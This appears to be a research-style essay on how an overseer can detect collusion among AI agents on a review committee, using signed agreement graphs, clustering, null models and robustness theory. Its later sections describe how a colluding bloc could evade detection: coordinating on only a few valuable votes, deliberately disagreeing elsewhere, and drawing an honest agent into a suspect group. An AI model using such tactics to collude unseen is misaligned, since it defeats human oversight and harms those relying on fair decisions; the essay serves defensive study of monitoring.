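They then made two comparisons. First, they divided the average weight between agents with the same label by the average weight between agents with different labels. Second, they used the Louvain method, a standard way of finding communities in a graph, and measured how well the communities matched the labels with adjusted mutual information, which is close to 0 for unrelated divisions and 1 for identical ones. Each comparison had two significance tests, and Del Giudice and colleagues reported factions only when all four were significant at the 5% level after a Holm–Bonferroni correction.

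All 24 experiments with true or shuffled labels met this rule, and none of the 12 without labels did. These are the ranges of the average scores:

| Labels the agents saw | Communities compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled | Displayed labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
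| Shuffled | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

With shuffled labels, the true families met the rule only in the two experiments with families of four, three and two. Giving all nine of those agents false labels forces one whole family to share a label, so the grouping by label overlaps with the grouping by family. Model names may carry reputations, so the researchers also tried colours such as teal and coral as labels. The groups followed the colours too, with a score as high as 0.95.

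The scores without labels show that agents from the same family do not always form a visible group, which is good news for an overseer. But agents in these games chose among one another, whereas most of the evidence on shared errors comes from questions with right answers. When agents answered hard science questions while electing a leader, the groups without labels again showed no factions.

Correlation clustering might not have found the same groups. Louvain used the number of matching votes between each pair of agents, with no negative edges, and that number also rises when two agents write to each other more often. The ratio has a similar weakness, because pairs that never wrote to each other count as zero in its averages. Some of the division may therefore reflect whom the agents contacted rather than how they voted. An overseer with only a list of votes might see a weaker split.

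These factions may not be innocent. Agents are not colluding if they merely trust votes from their own label a little more, but if they agree to remove everyone with another label, they are cooperating towards an end that nobody approved. Hammond and colleagues' broad definition of collusion would cover that even without secrecy. The messages were consistent with some coordination around the labels. The factions also hurt performance, since groups with visible labels used 55% more text on average and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

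### Camps that form on their own

Unlabeled agents from the same model can also fall into camps. In *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, three copies of a model each started with a positive or negative relation to each of the others. In each of ten rounds, every agent learned how it and its partner related to the third agent, and then stated its new relation to the partner. The agents had no other task, and nobody asked them to form alliances.

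A trio counted as balanced if every relation was mutual and the triangle was k-balanced. Of the 64 ways to assign the six starting relations, five (7.8%) are balanced. The study ran each starting assignment ten times under six versions of the instructions, which described the relations as relationships, appraisals or opinions and varied which relations an agent had to compare.

| Model | Balanced trios after ten rounds, lowest to highest version |
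|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 19%–100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0%–98% |
| Mistral | 8%–23% (refused one version) |

The wording had a large effect. Mistral's lowest figure, found in two versions, equals the share of trios balanced at the start, so there is no sign that interaction helped in those cases. Results differed in larger groups. With ten agents, Llama 3 8B reached balance in all ten runs of two versions, although a random set of relations among ten agents would almost never be balanced. The larger Llama model reached balance in only two runs of one version.

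A signed graph of what agents think of each other can fit a partition perfectly even if the agents planned nothing. This is weak evidence about votes on grants, because these agents only stated their attitudes and made no other decisions. The risk of mistaking such agreement for collusion seems greatest where agents rate each other's work and can see the ratings, since an agent might then adjust its ratings to match those of its friends.

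### Four controls

An overseer can try to rule out these causes before calling a group a bloc.

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Compare pairs within one model family | The family's average level of agreement, and favouritism between family labels | Closer kinship within the family, different prompts, camps |
| Compare with the same models run apart | Shared training, prompts and tempting options | Labels, honest persuasion, camps |
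| Shuffle or hide labels | Favouritism based on labels | Shared errors, camps |
| Give shared errors more weight | Agreement that comes from accuracy | Shared errors from any cause |

Comparing only within a family makes sense if members of a family resemble each other about equally and differ from outsiders. Some evidence fits this. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families, across 210 pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation was 0.19 higher within families on one dataset but 0.08 lower on another. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) could not distinguish pairs within a family from other pairs on rough numerical estimates.

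Some models within a family are also more alike than others. The nearly identical pairs in Ali's study were successive releases within one family. Hossain and colleagues trained two versions of a Qwen model that differed only in their random seed, and the two versions' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If A and B are the same release and C is an older one, A and B will probably agree with each other more than with C, even if they aren't colluding. If a colluding bloc includes every agent from a family, the overseer has no innocent pair from that family to compare it with.

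Running the agents in isolation gives a more exact baseline. The overseer runs separate copies of each agent on each application many times, with the committee's prompt but no contact with other agents. The share of runs in which an agent votes yes on an application replaces the null model's estimate in the earlier formula for chance agreement. Adding the results over all applications gives the expected agreement for each pair.

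The earlier example of 100 applications shows how much this can matter. Based on a pool of outside agents, two independent members would be expected to agree 74.3 times on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9. Suppose that A and B are copies of one model. Across repeated solo runs, the model gives the same vote 95% of the time on each of 80 applications, including 20 that split the pool, and is evenly divided on each of the other 20. Two independent copies would then agree 80 × 0.905 + 20 × 0.5 = 82.4 times on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4. If A and B agreed 84 times, they would be 2.5 standard deviations above the average based on the pool, but less than half a standard deviation above the average for two copies of their model. If they agreed 95 times, their agreement would be unusually high by either standard.

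This calculation assumes that copies run separately make independent errors once the overseer accounts for how the model usually answers each question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* supports that assumption. After subtracting the average error for each question and run, it found correlations between −0.010 and 0.032 for two answers from the same model. Without the adjustment for differences between runs, the correlation reached 0.65 for one model, because some runs used different versions of the prompt. So a baseline whose prompt differs even slightly from the committee's could make innocent agents look dependent.

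A bigger weakness of using agents run separately as the baseline is that they cannot persuade each other, see labels or form camps. If A and B agree more often in committee than apart, honest discussion may explain it. To distinguish that from collusion, an overseer needs a different comparison, such as committees openly allowed to coordinate. The baseline can also hide real collusion. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) found that copies of one model can break a rule together by making the same choice without communicating, and that in mixed groups they match their own model most often. Copies run separately would make the same choices, so the overseer would count this agreement as normal.

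Shuffling the labels that agents see separates a label's effect from that of the model behind it. If the same agents stay together when their labels change, the labels did not cause the group. This takes new runs, because an overseer cannot change what agents saw in the past. Reshuffling labels in an old record, as Del Giudice and colleagues did 1,000 times for each run in one of their significance tests, only shows whether groups match labels better than chance would explain. It cannot show whether the label or the model is responsible, because the two go together in ordinary records.

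A group that follows the labels when they are shuffled may still be colluding, since colluding agents may use labels to find partners. Hiding the labels altogether is worthwhile because it removes both this way of finding partners and any harmless preference based on labels. Neither shuffling nor hiding labels removes shared errors, because an agent's training stays the same whatever its label.

Shared errors deserve more weight than shared correct answers because they are much stronger evidence that two agents are not independent. If two agents are independent and each is right on 92% of yes-or-no questions, both are right on 84.6% of questions and both are wrong on 0.64%. If one copies the other, both are right on 92% and both are wrong on 8%. Copying therefore makes a shared correct answer only 1.09 times as likely, but a shared error 12.5 times as likely.

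Agents that don't collude can still make the same errors because their training was similar. Hossain and colleagues' judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and without colluding they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as expected from independent judges. An overseer who expected a factor of 1 from innocent agents and 12.5 from copying would strongly suspect these judges. Giving shared errors more weight removes the agreement that comes from accuracy, but it requires an answer key and relies more on the cases where similar training has the most effect.

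Without a key, the overseer could give more weight to agreement on rare answers. One natural weight is the answer's surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the share of other agents that give it. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used this measure on 105 models, asking most of them 96 questions such as "Name a tree" up to eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers about trees, so agreement on oak would get a weight of only 0.07, while agreement on an answer that 1% of models give would get 6.6.

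Rare answers can still be correlated across models, though. When the models avoided ketchup as their condiment, 91% of their answers were mustard. Models in the same family also shared particular rare answers more often than their overall rate of unusual answers would predict, although Parikh had too few answers to single out any pair. If A and B are copies of one model and both cast an unusual vote, the overseer should check how often that model casts it when run alone. A vote that only 1% of all agents would cast, but that this model casts half the time, should get a weight of 1, not 6.6.

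## Random errors in the signs

Even after an overseer has ruled out shared training, labels and camps, chance can put a pair of agents on the wrong side of the threshold. The fifth premise is that the partition is robust to such errors. Large groups usually remain intact, but a bloc of two or three often does not.

### The planted-partition model

The standard way to study random errors is to assume a planted partition, a true division of the agents into groups. Without errors, every pair in the same group would have a positive edge and every other pair a negative one. Each sign then flips independently with the same probability p, where p is below one half. The overseer sees only the resulting signs. Makarychev, Makarychev and Vijayaraghavan (2014), in *Correlation Clustering with Noisy Partial Information*, trace this model to work by Ben-Dor and colleagues in 1999.

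If P is the true partition, the edges it frustrates are exactly the ones that chance flipped. Suppose the graph has m edges and P frustrates F of them. The probability of the observed signs, known as the likelihood of P, is then

p^F × (1 − p)^(m − F).

Each additional frustrated edge multiplies the likelihood by p/(1 − p), which is less than 1 when p is below one half. The partition with the fewest frustrated edges therefore has the highest likelihood, and the overseer can find it without knowing p. Mazumdar and Saha (2017) note the same equivalence in *Clustering with Noisy Queries*.

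In the earlier committee of seven, the partition into two camps frustrates two edges, and the best partition that separates A from B frustrates three. If 20% of signs are wrong, the two-camp partition has 0.8/0.2 = 4 times the likelihood of the other. If 40% are wrong, the ratio is only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

When error rates differ between pairs, counting frustrated edges no longer gives the most likely partition. If the sign between i and j is wrong with probability p_ij, the overseer should give that edge the weight ln((1 − p_ij)/p_ij) and minimise the total weight of frustrated edges. A sign that is wrong 10% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is wrong 40% of the time gets 0.4.

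Positive and negative edges may also need different weights. Suppose 10% of the pairs inside groups have a wrong minus, and 30% of the pairs in different groups have a wrong plus. A positive edge should then weigh ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.1 and a negative edge ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.9, so equal weights would give agreements too much influence.

Even the most likely partition can be improbable. In the three-agent example from the section on ties, A agrees with B and B with C, but A disagrees with C. If each sign has a 20% chance of being wrong and all five partitions were equally likely beforehand, each of the three tied partitions has a probability of only 30%.

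### What theory guarantees for large groups

Extra agents help because each one provides evidence about all the others. *Clustering with a faulty oracle* (Larsen, Mitzenmacher and Tsourakakis, 2020) uses this in an algorithm for two groups. To decide whether A and B belong together, the algorithm compares the signs of a third agent's edges to A and B. Matching signs count as a vote for putting A and B together, and different signs as a vote for separating them. A vote is correct if both signs are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)² + p².

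With 20% of signs wrong, each vote is correct 68% of the time. In a committee of ten, the majority of the eight other agents would be correct about 85% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. That is only slightly better than the direct sign between A and B, which is correct 80% of the time. In a committee of 100, the majority of the 98 others would be correct 99.99% of the time.

*Spectral Robustness for Correlation Clustering Reconstruction in Semi-Adversarial Models* (Chierichetti, Panconesi and colleagues, 2021) shows how accurate the signs must be to recover a fixed number of groups of nearly equal size. Suppose there are n agents and each sign is correct with probability 1/2 + ε. The threshold for ε is around 1/√n. No method can recover the partition even roughly when ε is well below this value, but when ε is well above it, a method can place all but a tiny share of the agents correctly.

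A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Each agent has about n edges, and its right signs outnumber its wrong ones by 2εn on average. Chance makes this surplus vary by about √n, so the surplus is distinguishable from chance only if ε is larger than about 1/√n. For 10,000 agents, this threshold is one percentage point, so signs that are right 55% of the time would be ample.

Blocs are usually much smaller than the rest of the committee, so results for unequal groups matter more to an overseer. According to Mazumdar and Saha, the original algorithm of Bansal, Blum and Chawla recovers groups larger than about √(n log n), where n is the number of agents. They also report that a 2010 algorithm by Mathieu and Schudy works when every group has at least about √n members, which is about 100 when there are 10,000 agents.

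That limit applies to fast algorithms. *Statistical-Computational Tradeoffs in Planted Problems and Submatrix Localization* (Chen and Xu, 2014) shows that an exhaustive search for the most likely partition can recover much smaller groups, down to a size that grows only with the logarithm of n if the error rates stay fixed. Chen and Xu conjecture that no fast algorithm can recover groups nearly that small. An overseer with a small committee can search exhaustively, so only the logarithmic limit applies.

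These results mostly assume that every pair has a sign, but Makarychev and colleagues designed an algorithm for incomplete graphs, where some pairs have none. It represents each agent as an arrow of length 1 and turns the arrows so that those joined by positive edges point in similar directions and those joined by negative edges point in different ones. It then groups agents whose arrows nearly coincide. The guarantee holds only if each group is well connected inside, there are enough edges between groups, and all agents in a group have similar numbers of edges.

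They tested it on random graphs with four equal groups and 20% of the signs wrong, running it four times at each size.

| Members | Pairs with an edge | Members in the wrong group, average |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 19% | 1.25% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 13% | 0% |

So clustering can recover a graph's groups almost perfectly even when most of the edges are missing and a fifth of the rest have the wrong sign. But the smallest group in these tests had 50 members.

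### Ten agents and a bloc of two or three

The guarantees describe what happens as n grows, and for a small committee they can be too loose to rule anything out. Makarychev and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how many edges beyond the minimum a fast algorithm frustrates, but the bound includes a term that grows as n log³ n. For ten agents, this is 122 before multiplying by the theorem's constants, while ten agents have only 45 edges.

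*Error Bounds for Correlation Clustering* (Joachims and Hopcroft, 2005) derives an error bound that holds for any number of objects. A wrong partition that differs from the true one on d pairs can fit the observed signs as well as the true one only if at least half of those d signs are wrong. Joachims and Hopcroft bound the probability of this for each partition and add up the bounds. In their example, with 3,000 objects in three equal groups and error rates equivalent to 25% wrong signs, at most 215 objects are misplaced, with 95% confidence.

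With ten agents and 10% wrong signs, the same argument can't rule out, at the same level of confidence, even a partition that is wrong about all 45 pairs. Adding up so many bounds greatly exaggerates the risk, so the method may still work on small committees, but the overseer has to calculate the risk for them directly.

One way for a group to break up is for a member's own signs to go wrong. If more than half of its edges to the rest of its group have the wrong sign, moving that member into a group by itself leaves fewer frustrated edges. If exactly half are wrong, the two partitions tie. With 10% of signs wrong, the chances for any one member are:

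| Size of the true group | More than half wrong | Exactly half wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | Impossible |
| 3 | 1% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.09% | Impossible |

Only one sign links the members of a two-agent bloc, and adding agents to the committee does not make the bloc easier to detect, as an example from Mazumdar and Saha shows. Suppose either A and B form a pair and C is alone, or B and C form a pair and A is alone. The two partitions differ only on the edges A–B and B–C, so the other agents' edges cannot help tell them apart. An overseer who chooses the partition with fewer frustrated edges, and tosses a coin for ties, chooses wrongly with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p. If 10% of signs are wrong, the overseer chooses wrongly one time in ten, whatever the committee's size.

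False groups are a bigger problem than lost ones. If two of ten agents collude and the eight honest agents form no groups, only one of the 45 edges should be positive. With 10% of signs wrong, the graph has on average 0.9 true positive edges and 4.4 false ones, so about five in six positive edges join agents that aren't colluding with each other.

Three agents that all agree are harder to explain by chance. Ten honest agents contain 120 sets of three, and if each pair has a 10% chance of a false plus, an average of only 0.12 of those sets would be all positive. With 30% wrong signs the average rises to 3.2, and with twenty agents and 10% wrong signs it is 1.1. Chen and Xu's logarithmic limit exists because, below a certain size, groups like the one the overseer is looking for arise by chance alone.

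### How many decisions a sign needs

The error rate p depends on how many decisions each pair shares. Suppose two members of a bloc agree on 80% of decisions and any other pair agrees on 50%, and the overseer marks a pair plus if it agrees on more than 65%. A sign is then wrong only if the observed agreement rate differs from the true rate by at least 15 percentage points.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this happens. The chance that an average of T independent yes-or-no observations strays by at least d in a given direction is no more than exp(−2Td²). With d = 0.15 the limit is

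exp(−0.045T).

The chance that a pair's sign is wrong is at most 10.5% after 50 shared decisions and 1.1% after 100. Twenty agents have 190 pairs, so the expected number of wrong signs is at most about 20 after 50 decisions and about 2 after 100. That bound falls below 0.05 after 184 decisions.

The inequality gives a conservative bound. If the twenty agents contain one bloc of three, an exact calculation gives about 3 wrong signs after 50 decisions and 0.2 after 100. Even 3 wrong signs is a lot, because the bloc has only three positive edges of its own, so about half the positive edges in the graph would be false.

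Collusion is harder to detect when the honest agents are accurate, because accurate agents agree more than half the time. If pairs that weren't colluding agreed on 70% of decisions and the overseer moved the threshold to 75%, the distance d would fall from 0.15 to 0.05. The overseer would then need nine times as many decisions, so reaching the same limit would take 900 decisions instead of 100. Few committees make that many decisions before someone updates one of the models.

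### Errors that occur together

Joachims and Hopcroft say the biggest assumption in their model is that the edges are independent. Agents' votes violate this assumption because one fault can affect many signs.

A fault in one agent affects all its edges. Suppose twenty agents form two camps of ten, and the software that logs the votes swaps yes and no for one agent, G. G now appears to disagree with the nine others in its camp and agree with the ten agents in the other camp, so 19 of the 190 signs, or 10%, are wrong. If the same number of errors were spread at random, each agent would have about two wrong signs, and the best partition would probably still show the true camps. With G's votes swapped, the best partition puts G in the wrong camp and leaves no frustrated edges, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the signs are right.

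An agent that votes erratically causes a milder version of this fault. Its rate of agreement with every other agent moves towards 50%, which is below the 65% threshold, so nearly all its edges become negative. If it belongs to a bloc, the clustering will separate it from the other members.

An ambiguous question affects many pairs at once. For example, 20 of 100 applications might use the same unclear phrase. Ten of the twenty agents read it one way and vote yes on all 20, and the other ten read it the other way and vote no. On the remaining 80 applications, every agent votes by coin toss. Two agents with the same reading agree on 60 applications on average, and their chance of exceeding the 65% threshold rises from 0.09% to 11%. There are 90 such pairs, so about ten of them get a false plus. These false pluses all connect agents with the same reading, so they reinforce one another and can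 make each set of agents look like a real group.

Collecting more answers does not remove an error that the answers share. Mazumdar and Saha looked at data from crowd workers who judged whether two database records described the same thing, and found that taking the majority of several workers' answers sometimes increased the number of errors.

Signs also depend on one another because they come from the same votes. If three signs were set by independent coin tosses, the triangle would have exactly one negative edge with probability 3/8. But if three agents vote by coin toss on a single application, their signs never form such a triangle, because the vote splits the agents into at most two groups, with agreement within each group and disagreement between them. This effect fades as votes accumulate, but in a short record it can make the signs from random votes fit a clustering better than independent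 random signs would.

### Testing a whole partition against chance

A solver returns a best partition even when the signs are random. Gallo and colleagues generated signed graphs with no planted groups and minimised the number of frustrated edges. They got 25 groups when most edges were negative, six when the signs were about evenly mixed, and one when most were positive. They call this overfitting, or mistaking noise for a real pattern.

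To test whether a partition reflects more than noise, the overseer can compare it with the best partitions of randomised data:

1. Find the smallest number of frustrated edges in the real graph.
2. Generate many random graphs that share chosen features with the real one, such as its number of positive edges.
3. Find the best partition of each random graph.
4. Count how often a random graph has as few frustrated edges as the real one, or fewer.

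The third step is essential. Gallo and colleagues discuss a looser rule, which keeps the partition of the real graph and checks whether it frustrates fewer edges there than in an average random graph. The solver picked that partition because it frustrates few edges in the real graph, so it will usually pass even if the signs are noise. Choosing the partition that maximises the difference between the two counts still gave 13 groups on the first of their random graphs and five on the second.

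For a small committee, counting can replace simulation. Ten agents can be partitioned in 115,975 ways, and each partition perfectly fits exactly one of the 2^45 possible sets of signs. If every sign were a coin toss, a perfect fit would occur in about one in 300 million graphs, and six or fewer frustrated edges would occur in at most 3.2%. Joachims and Hopcroft give a formula for such a test, but it is too conservative for committees. With half the signs positive and a 5% significance level, even a perfect fit among fewer than 30 agents would not be significant.

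The result depends heavily on which features the random graphs keep. The foundation's committee of six had four positive edges, eleven negative ones and a perfect fit. This is how often random signs would fit perfectly under three null models:

| What the random graphs keep | Possible graphs | Perfect fits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the six agents | 32,768 | 203 | 0.6% |
| The total number of positive edges | 1,365 | 60 | 4.4% |
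| Each agent's number of positive edges | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The same graph is highly significant under the first null model and unremarkable under the third. *Proper network randomization is key to assessing social balance* (Hao and Kovács, 2023) found that the choice of null model also matters in real social networks. Earlier tests had given conflicting results about whether such networks are balanced. When the randomization preserved both the pattern of edges and each member's numbers of positive and negative edges, most of the networks consistently showed two-group balance.

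Keeping each agent's totals is sensible for a committee, because an agent that agrees with everyone should not count as evidence of a group. An overseer who has the votes should shuffle them and recompute the signs from each shuffled table. This preserves the dependence between signs that come from the same votes, which shuffling the signs would destroy. But the resulting graphs may have different numbers of positive edges, and a graph with few positive edges always has a low minimum frustration, because putting each agent in its own cluster frustrates only those edges.

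Gallo and colleagues prefer to build the protection against noise into the search. They choose the partition with the lowest value of

k(k + 1) ln N − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of groups and N the number of pairs. L is the likelihood of the signs when each group, and each pair of groups, has its own rates of positive and negative edges. The first term penalises extra groups. On the random graphs, this criterion always returned a single group.

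The penalty can make the criterion miss a small bloc, even if no sign is wrong. Consider a network of ten agents with positive edges inside the bloc and negative edges everywhere else, where the criterion picks the grouping with the lower score. For a bloc of three, putting everyone in one group scores 29.7 and separating the bloc from the other seven scores 22.8, so the criterion finds the bloc. For a bloc of two, the scores are 17.2 and 22.8, so it misses the bloc. The criterion also returned a single group for Gallo and colleagues' network of the US Senate, although few of its edges were frustrated.

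A significant result applies to the partition as a whole, not to each group in it. Among twenty agents, eighteen might fall into two honest camps so clearly that no random graph fits as well, while the other two form a group only because of one wrong sign. That pair needs the earlier test for single edges, corrected for all 190 possible pairs.

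## Agents that choose their behaviour to mislead

Random errors affect pairs of agents regardless of which agents are in them, but a colluding agent can choose its votes with the overseer's method in mind. Each vote affects that agent's agreement with every other agent. The sixth premise is that the partition remains accurate despite such choices.

### What a bloc controls

In a committee of n agents, a bloc of b members influences b(n − b) edges to outsiders and b(b − 1)/2 edges among its own members. Four colluders among twenty agents influence 64 + 6 = 70 of the 190 edges, or 37%. Random errors at a rate of 10% would flip only 19 edges.

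Each colluder can influence all 19 of its edges, but only 4 of each honest agent's 19 edges connect to colluders. The other 120 edges join the 16 honest agents to each other, and the colluders can change those only by persuading honest agents to vote differently. The evidence about how the honest agents relate to each other therefore stays largely intact, but all the evidence about the colluders comes from behaviour they chose.

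Theorists model deliberate deception as an adversary that may change some of the signs. Makarychev and colleagues use a mild adversary, which may choose the sign of an edge only if that edge is randomly selected, independently of the others. It cannot choose agents and control all their edges, as a bloc does.

A bloc still has only limited control over its edges. Suppose honest agents A and B agree on 30% of applications. A colluder G can match both of them on those applications but only one of them on each of the rest, so its rates of agreement with A and B add up to at most 130%. G could have positive edges to both if a positive edge requires agreement on more than half of applications, but not if it requires 70%. Most of the theory lets the adversary set each sign separately, so it overstates how much control agents have over the signs through their votes.

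### Changes before and after the noise

To the random noise described earlier, which leaves each sign as it was with probability 1/2 + ε, Chierichetti and colleagues add an adversary that may change a limited number of signs anywhere in the graph. A pre-adversary makes its changes before the noise, and a post-adversary makes them afterwards. In both cases the aim is to place all but a vanishing share of the n agents correctly, which is possible only if the number of changes stays far below these levels:

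| | Changes before the noise | Changes after the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Any algorithm | n² | εn² |
| Semidefinite programming | Not analysed | εn² |
| Spectral method | n² | ε²n² |

Semidefinite programming is the approach described earlier that represents agents as arrows. The spectral method, which is much faster, gives each agent a few numbers that capture the strongest patterns in the whole table of signs, then groups agents with similar numbers.

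An adversary that acts before the noise does less damage than one that acts after it, because the noise also erases some of the adversary's changes. If each sign is right with probability 1/2 + ε, the noise is equivalent to keeping a random share 2ε of the signs and replacing the rest with coin tosses. Suppose there are 100 agents, and so 4,950 pairs, and each sign is right 60% of the time. About 990 signs then carry information and 3,960 are coin tosses. If a pre-adversary changes 990 signs, the noise overwrites about 792 of those changes. A post-adversary that knows which 990 signs are still informative can replace exactly those with coin tosses, which removes all the information about which agents are colluding.

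The spectral method tolerates fewer changes by a post-adversary than semidefinite programming does, because about ε²n² changes are enough to create a false pattern as strong as the true one. Semidefinite programming works until the number of changes approaches the most that any algorithm can tolerate.

An agent that chooses its strategy before the voting resembles a pre-adversary, because the randomness in everyone's answers comes later. An agent that sees the other votes before casting its own is closer to a post-adversary, so an overseer can reduce its advantage by keeping votes secret until all are in.

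These budgets can be small compared with what agents control. With 10,000 agents and signs that are right 55% of the time, n² is 100 million, εn² is 5 million and ε²n² is 250,000. The table of signs lists every pair twice, so a bloc of just 100 agents influences about 2 million entries. That is eight times ε²n², the spectral method's level for changes made after the noise. This comparison is rough because the theorems leave out constant factors. A larger committee would not help if the bloc remained 1% of the agents, because it would still influence about 2% of the pairs, while the guarantees require the adversary's share to shrink towards zero.

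### When whole agents are corrupt

Chierichetti and colleagues require nearly every agent to be in the right cluster, which is too much to expect if a fixed share of agents can disguise themselves. A more modest goal is to keep the damage proportional to the number of corrupt agents. Researchers have studied this goal in the stochastic block model, in which two nodes are more likely to have an edge if they belong to the same community. This is a form of the planted-partition model if an edge counts as a plus and a missing edge as a minus.

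Liu and Moitra (2022), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Community Detection*, let an adversary choose a share of the nodes and rewire all their edges. They show that this can defeat the natural method of assigning each node to the community that most of its neighbours belong to. Suppose each node has on average 11 neighbours in its own community and 9 in the other. If a fifth of the nodes send all their edges to the opposite community, an honest node has on average 8.8 neighbours in its own community and 11.2 in the other. The method would then assign most nodes to the wrong community, even if it started from the correct communities.

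Their own algorithm checks large sets of nodes together. It starts from a rough division and sets aside as few nodes as possible so that every sizeable set of the remaining nodes fits the division on balance. It then moves the nodes it set aside to the other community, since most of them were in the wrong one, and repeats. This works because corrupt nodes do not alter the edges among honest nodes, so a small number of them cannot hide a large set of misplaced nodes. For two communities, the expected share of misplaced nodes is at most a constant times the corrupt share, plus an error that is unavoidable even when every node is honest.

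Later work weakened the conditions. *Reaching Kesten-Stigum Threshold in the Stochastic Block Model under Node Corruptions* (Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2023) showed that an algorithm can do better than guessing when a small fixed share of nodes is corrupt, even if the communities are barely distinct enough to detect without corruption. *Rate-optimal community detection near the KS threshold via node-robust algorithms* (Ding, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with more than two communities, Liu and Moitra's guarantee needs a signal that grows as the 102nd power of the number of communities, and it gives an algorithm that needs only a little more than the square of that number.

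The newest result is for sparse graphs, where each node has only a few edges, as when agents rarely review the same applications. In *Optimal Robust Community Detection*, Hopkins, Hua and colleagues (2026) get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy for two communities, even when an adversary adds or removes a small fixed share of the edges. Corrupting whole nodes in such graphs can be treated as corrupting edges, so the result also covers a small bloc of misleading agents.

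All these guarantees keep the honest majority from being misclustered, but they are much weaker for the corrupt agents. If 2% of agents are colluding and an algorithm misplaces 2% of agents, the misplaced agents may be exactly the colluders. That result would be excellent for studying communities but useless to an overseer trying to find the colluding bloc.

### Two ways to be wrong with a perfect fit

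An exact method does not solve this problem because it takes the signs as given. When some of the changes to them are deliberate, the partition with the fewest frustrated edges may not be the most likely one. Liu and Moitra point out that an adversary who controls well-connected nodes can make the best division into two halves almost unrelated to the true communities.

One possible failure is that the bloc goes unseen. Suppose E and F are colluding in a committee of six, and the signs are:

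| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | − | − | + | − |
| B | | − | − | + | − |
| C | | | + | − | + |
| D | | | | − | + |
| E | | | | | − |

Only the partition {A, B, E} and {C, D, F} leaves no frustrated edges. Putting E and F in a group of their own would frustrate five. E and F could produce this graph without any elaborate disguise, because E's own judgements may usually match those of A and B, and F's those of C and D, while E and F work together on the few applications that matter to them.

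In the other failure, colluding agents draw an honest agent into a suspect group. Suppose that among six agents, A to F, the agents A, B and C agree with one another, E and F collude and agree with each other, and every other pair disagrees. The perfect partition is {A, B, C}, {D} and {E, F}. If E and F start voting like D often enough to turn their edges to D positive, the perfect partition becomes {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, although D has not changed its votes. D, E and F now agree with one another and have the same signs towards everyone else, so the graph cannot be used to tell which of the three is honest.

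D is an easy target because it has no allies. If D had positive edges to three others in a group, moving it to E and F's cluster would frustrate those three edges and satisfy only two, so D would stay put. To draw in a target, a bloc needs more members than the target has allies. Honest reviewers with unusual judgement are therefore most at risk of a false accusation, and their independence is presumably part of their value to the foundation.

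### The price of looking independent

The best reply for the overseer is that the bloc loses influence when it disguises its votes. If every colluder voted as it would have honestly, no outcome would change. E and F can't vote like D on every application and also use those votes for their own ends. Reviewers who bid for one another's papers face a similar choice, since bids that look ordinary are less likely to win them the papers they want.

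Whether the overseer can measure the difference depends on how often the bloc acts. Suppose honest pairs agree on a share a of applications. The bloc votes together on a share s of them and votes honestly on the rest. Two of its members then agree on a share

s + (1 − s)a = a + s(1 − a).

Over T applications, they agree s(1 − a)T more times than an honest pair on average. The standard deviation for an honest pair is √(a(1 − a)T). In a committee of twenty, with 190 pairs to test, an excess must reach about 3.5 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. The average excess reaches that size when

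T = 12.25 × a / ((1 − a)s²).

With a record of this length, the overseer has roughly an even chance of detecting any given pair from the bloc.

| Share of applications coordinated | Applications needed if honest pairs agree 50% of the time | If they agree 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 306 | 1,225 |
| 10% | 1,225 | 4,900 |
| 2% | 30,625 | 122,500 |

If a bloc halves the share of votes it coordinates, the overseer needs a record four times as long to detect it. The bloc can therefore hide twice as many coordinated votes. With honest agreement at 50%, a bloc that coordinates on 2% of applications will have done so about 600 times before the overseer has an even chance of noticing a colluding pair.

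A bloc therefore has to give up a lot to avoid detection if it wants to control most decisions, but little if it wants only a few valuable ones. The earlier bloc that decided five grants out of 100 gave up almost nothing, because the other 95 votes were unanimous and its members could vote honestly with everyone else.

The calculation also assumes that the bloc votes honestly the rest of the time. If its members deliberately disagree on other applications, their average agreement can fall back to the normal level. This also hurts the bloc, because some of those votes go against the members' own judgement and may prevent outcomes they would have liked. But the overseer won't see that harm in a count of agreements, where a disagreement on one application cancels an agreement on another.

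A different score can prevent this cancelling. *BadLink* (2018), a system for finding groups of fraudulent accounts online, scores accounts on the suspicious activity they share. Ordinary activity, such as following celebrities, never lowers the score. An overseer could similarly add up only the agreements that are surprising under the null model. Honest pairs would also score some points by chance, so the overseer would have to compare each pair with others that have equally long records.

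In a large population, the overseer can also combine weak evidence from many pairs. *Community Detection in Random Networks* (Arias-Castro and Verzelen, 2013) shows how much a hidden group must stand out before any test can detect it. In its model, pairs inside the group are more likely to have an edge than other pairs. If we count each positive pair as an edge, the result applies roughly to 10,000 agents where 30% of ordinary pairs are positive. A bloc of 50 becomes detectable when about 62% of its own pairs are positive, and a bloc of 200 when about 43% are. Adding members is therefore risky for colluders, because the overseer can detect a larger bloc from a weaker excess of agreement.

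For small groups, the test that reaches this limit checks every possible set of the right size, which would take far too long for 50 agents among 10,000. *Computational Lower Bounds for Community Detection on Random Graphs* (Hajek, Wu and Xu, 2014) shows that fast methods fall short of exhaustive search here too, unless the graph is very sparse. This result assumes that finding hidden cliques (sets of nodes that are all joined to one another) is as hard as it seems.

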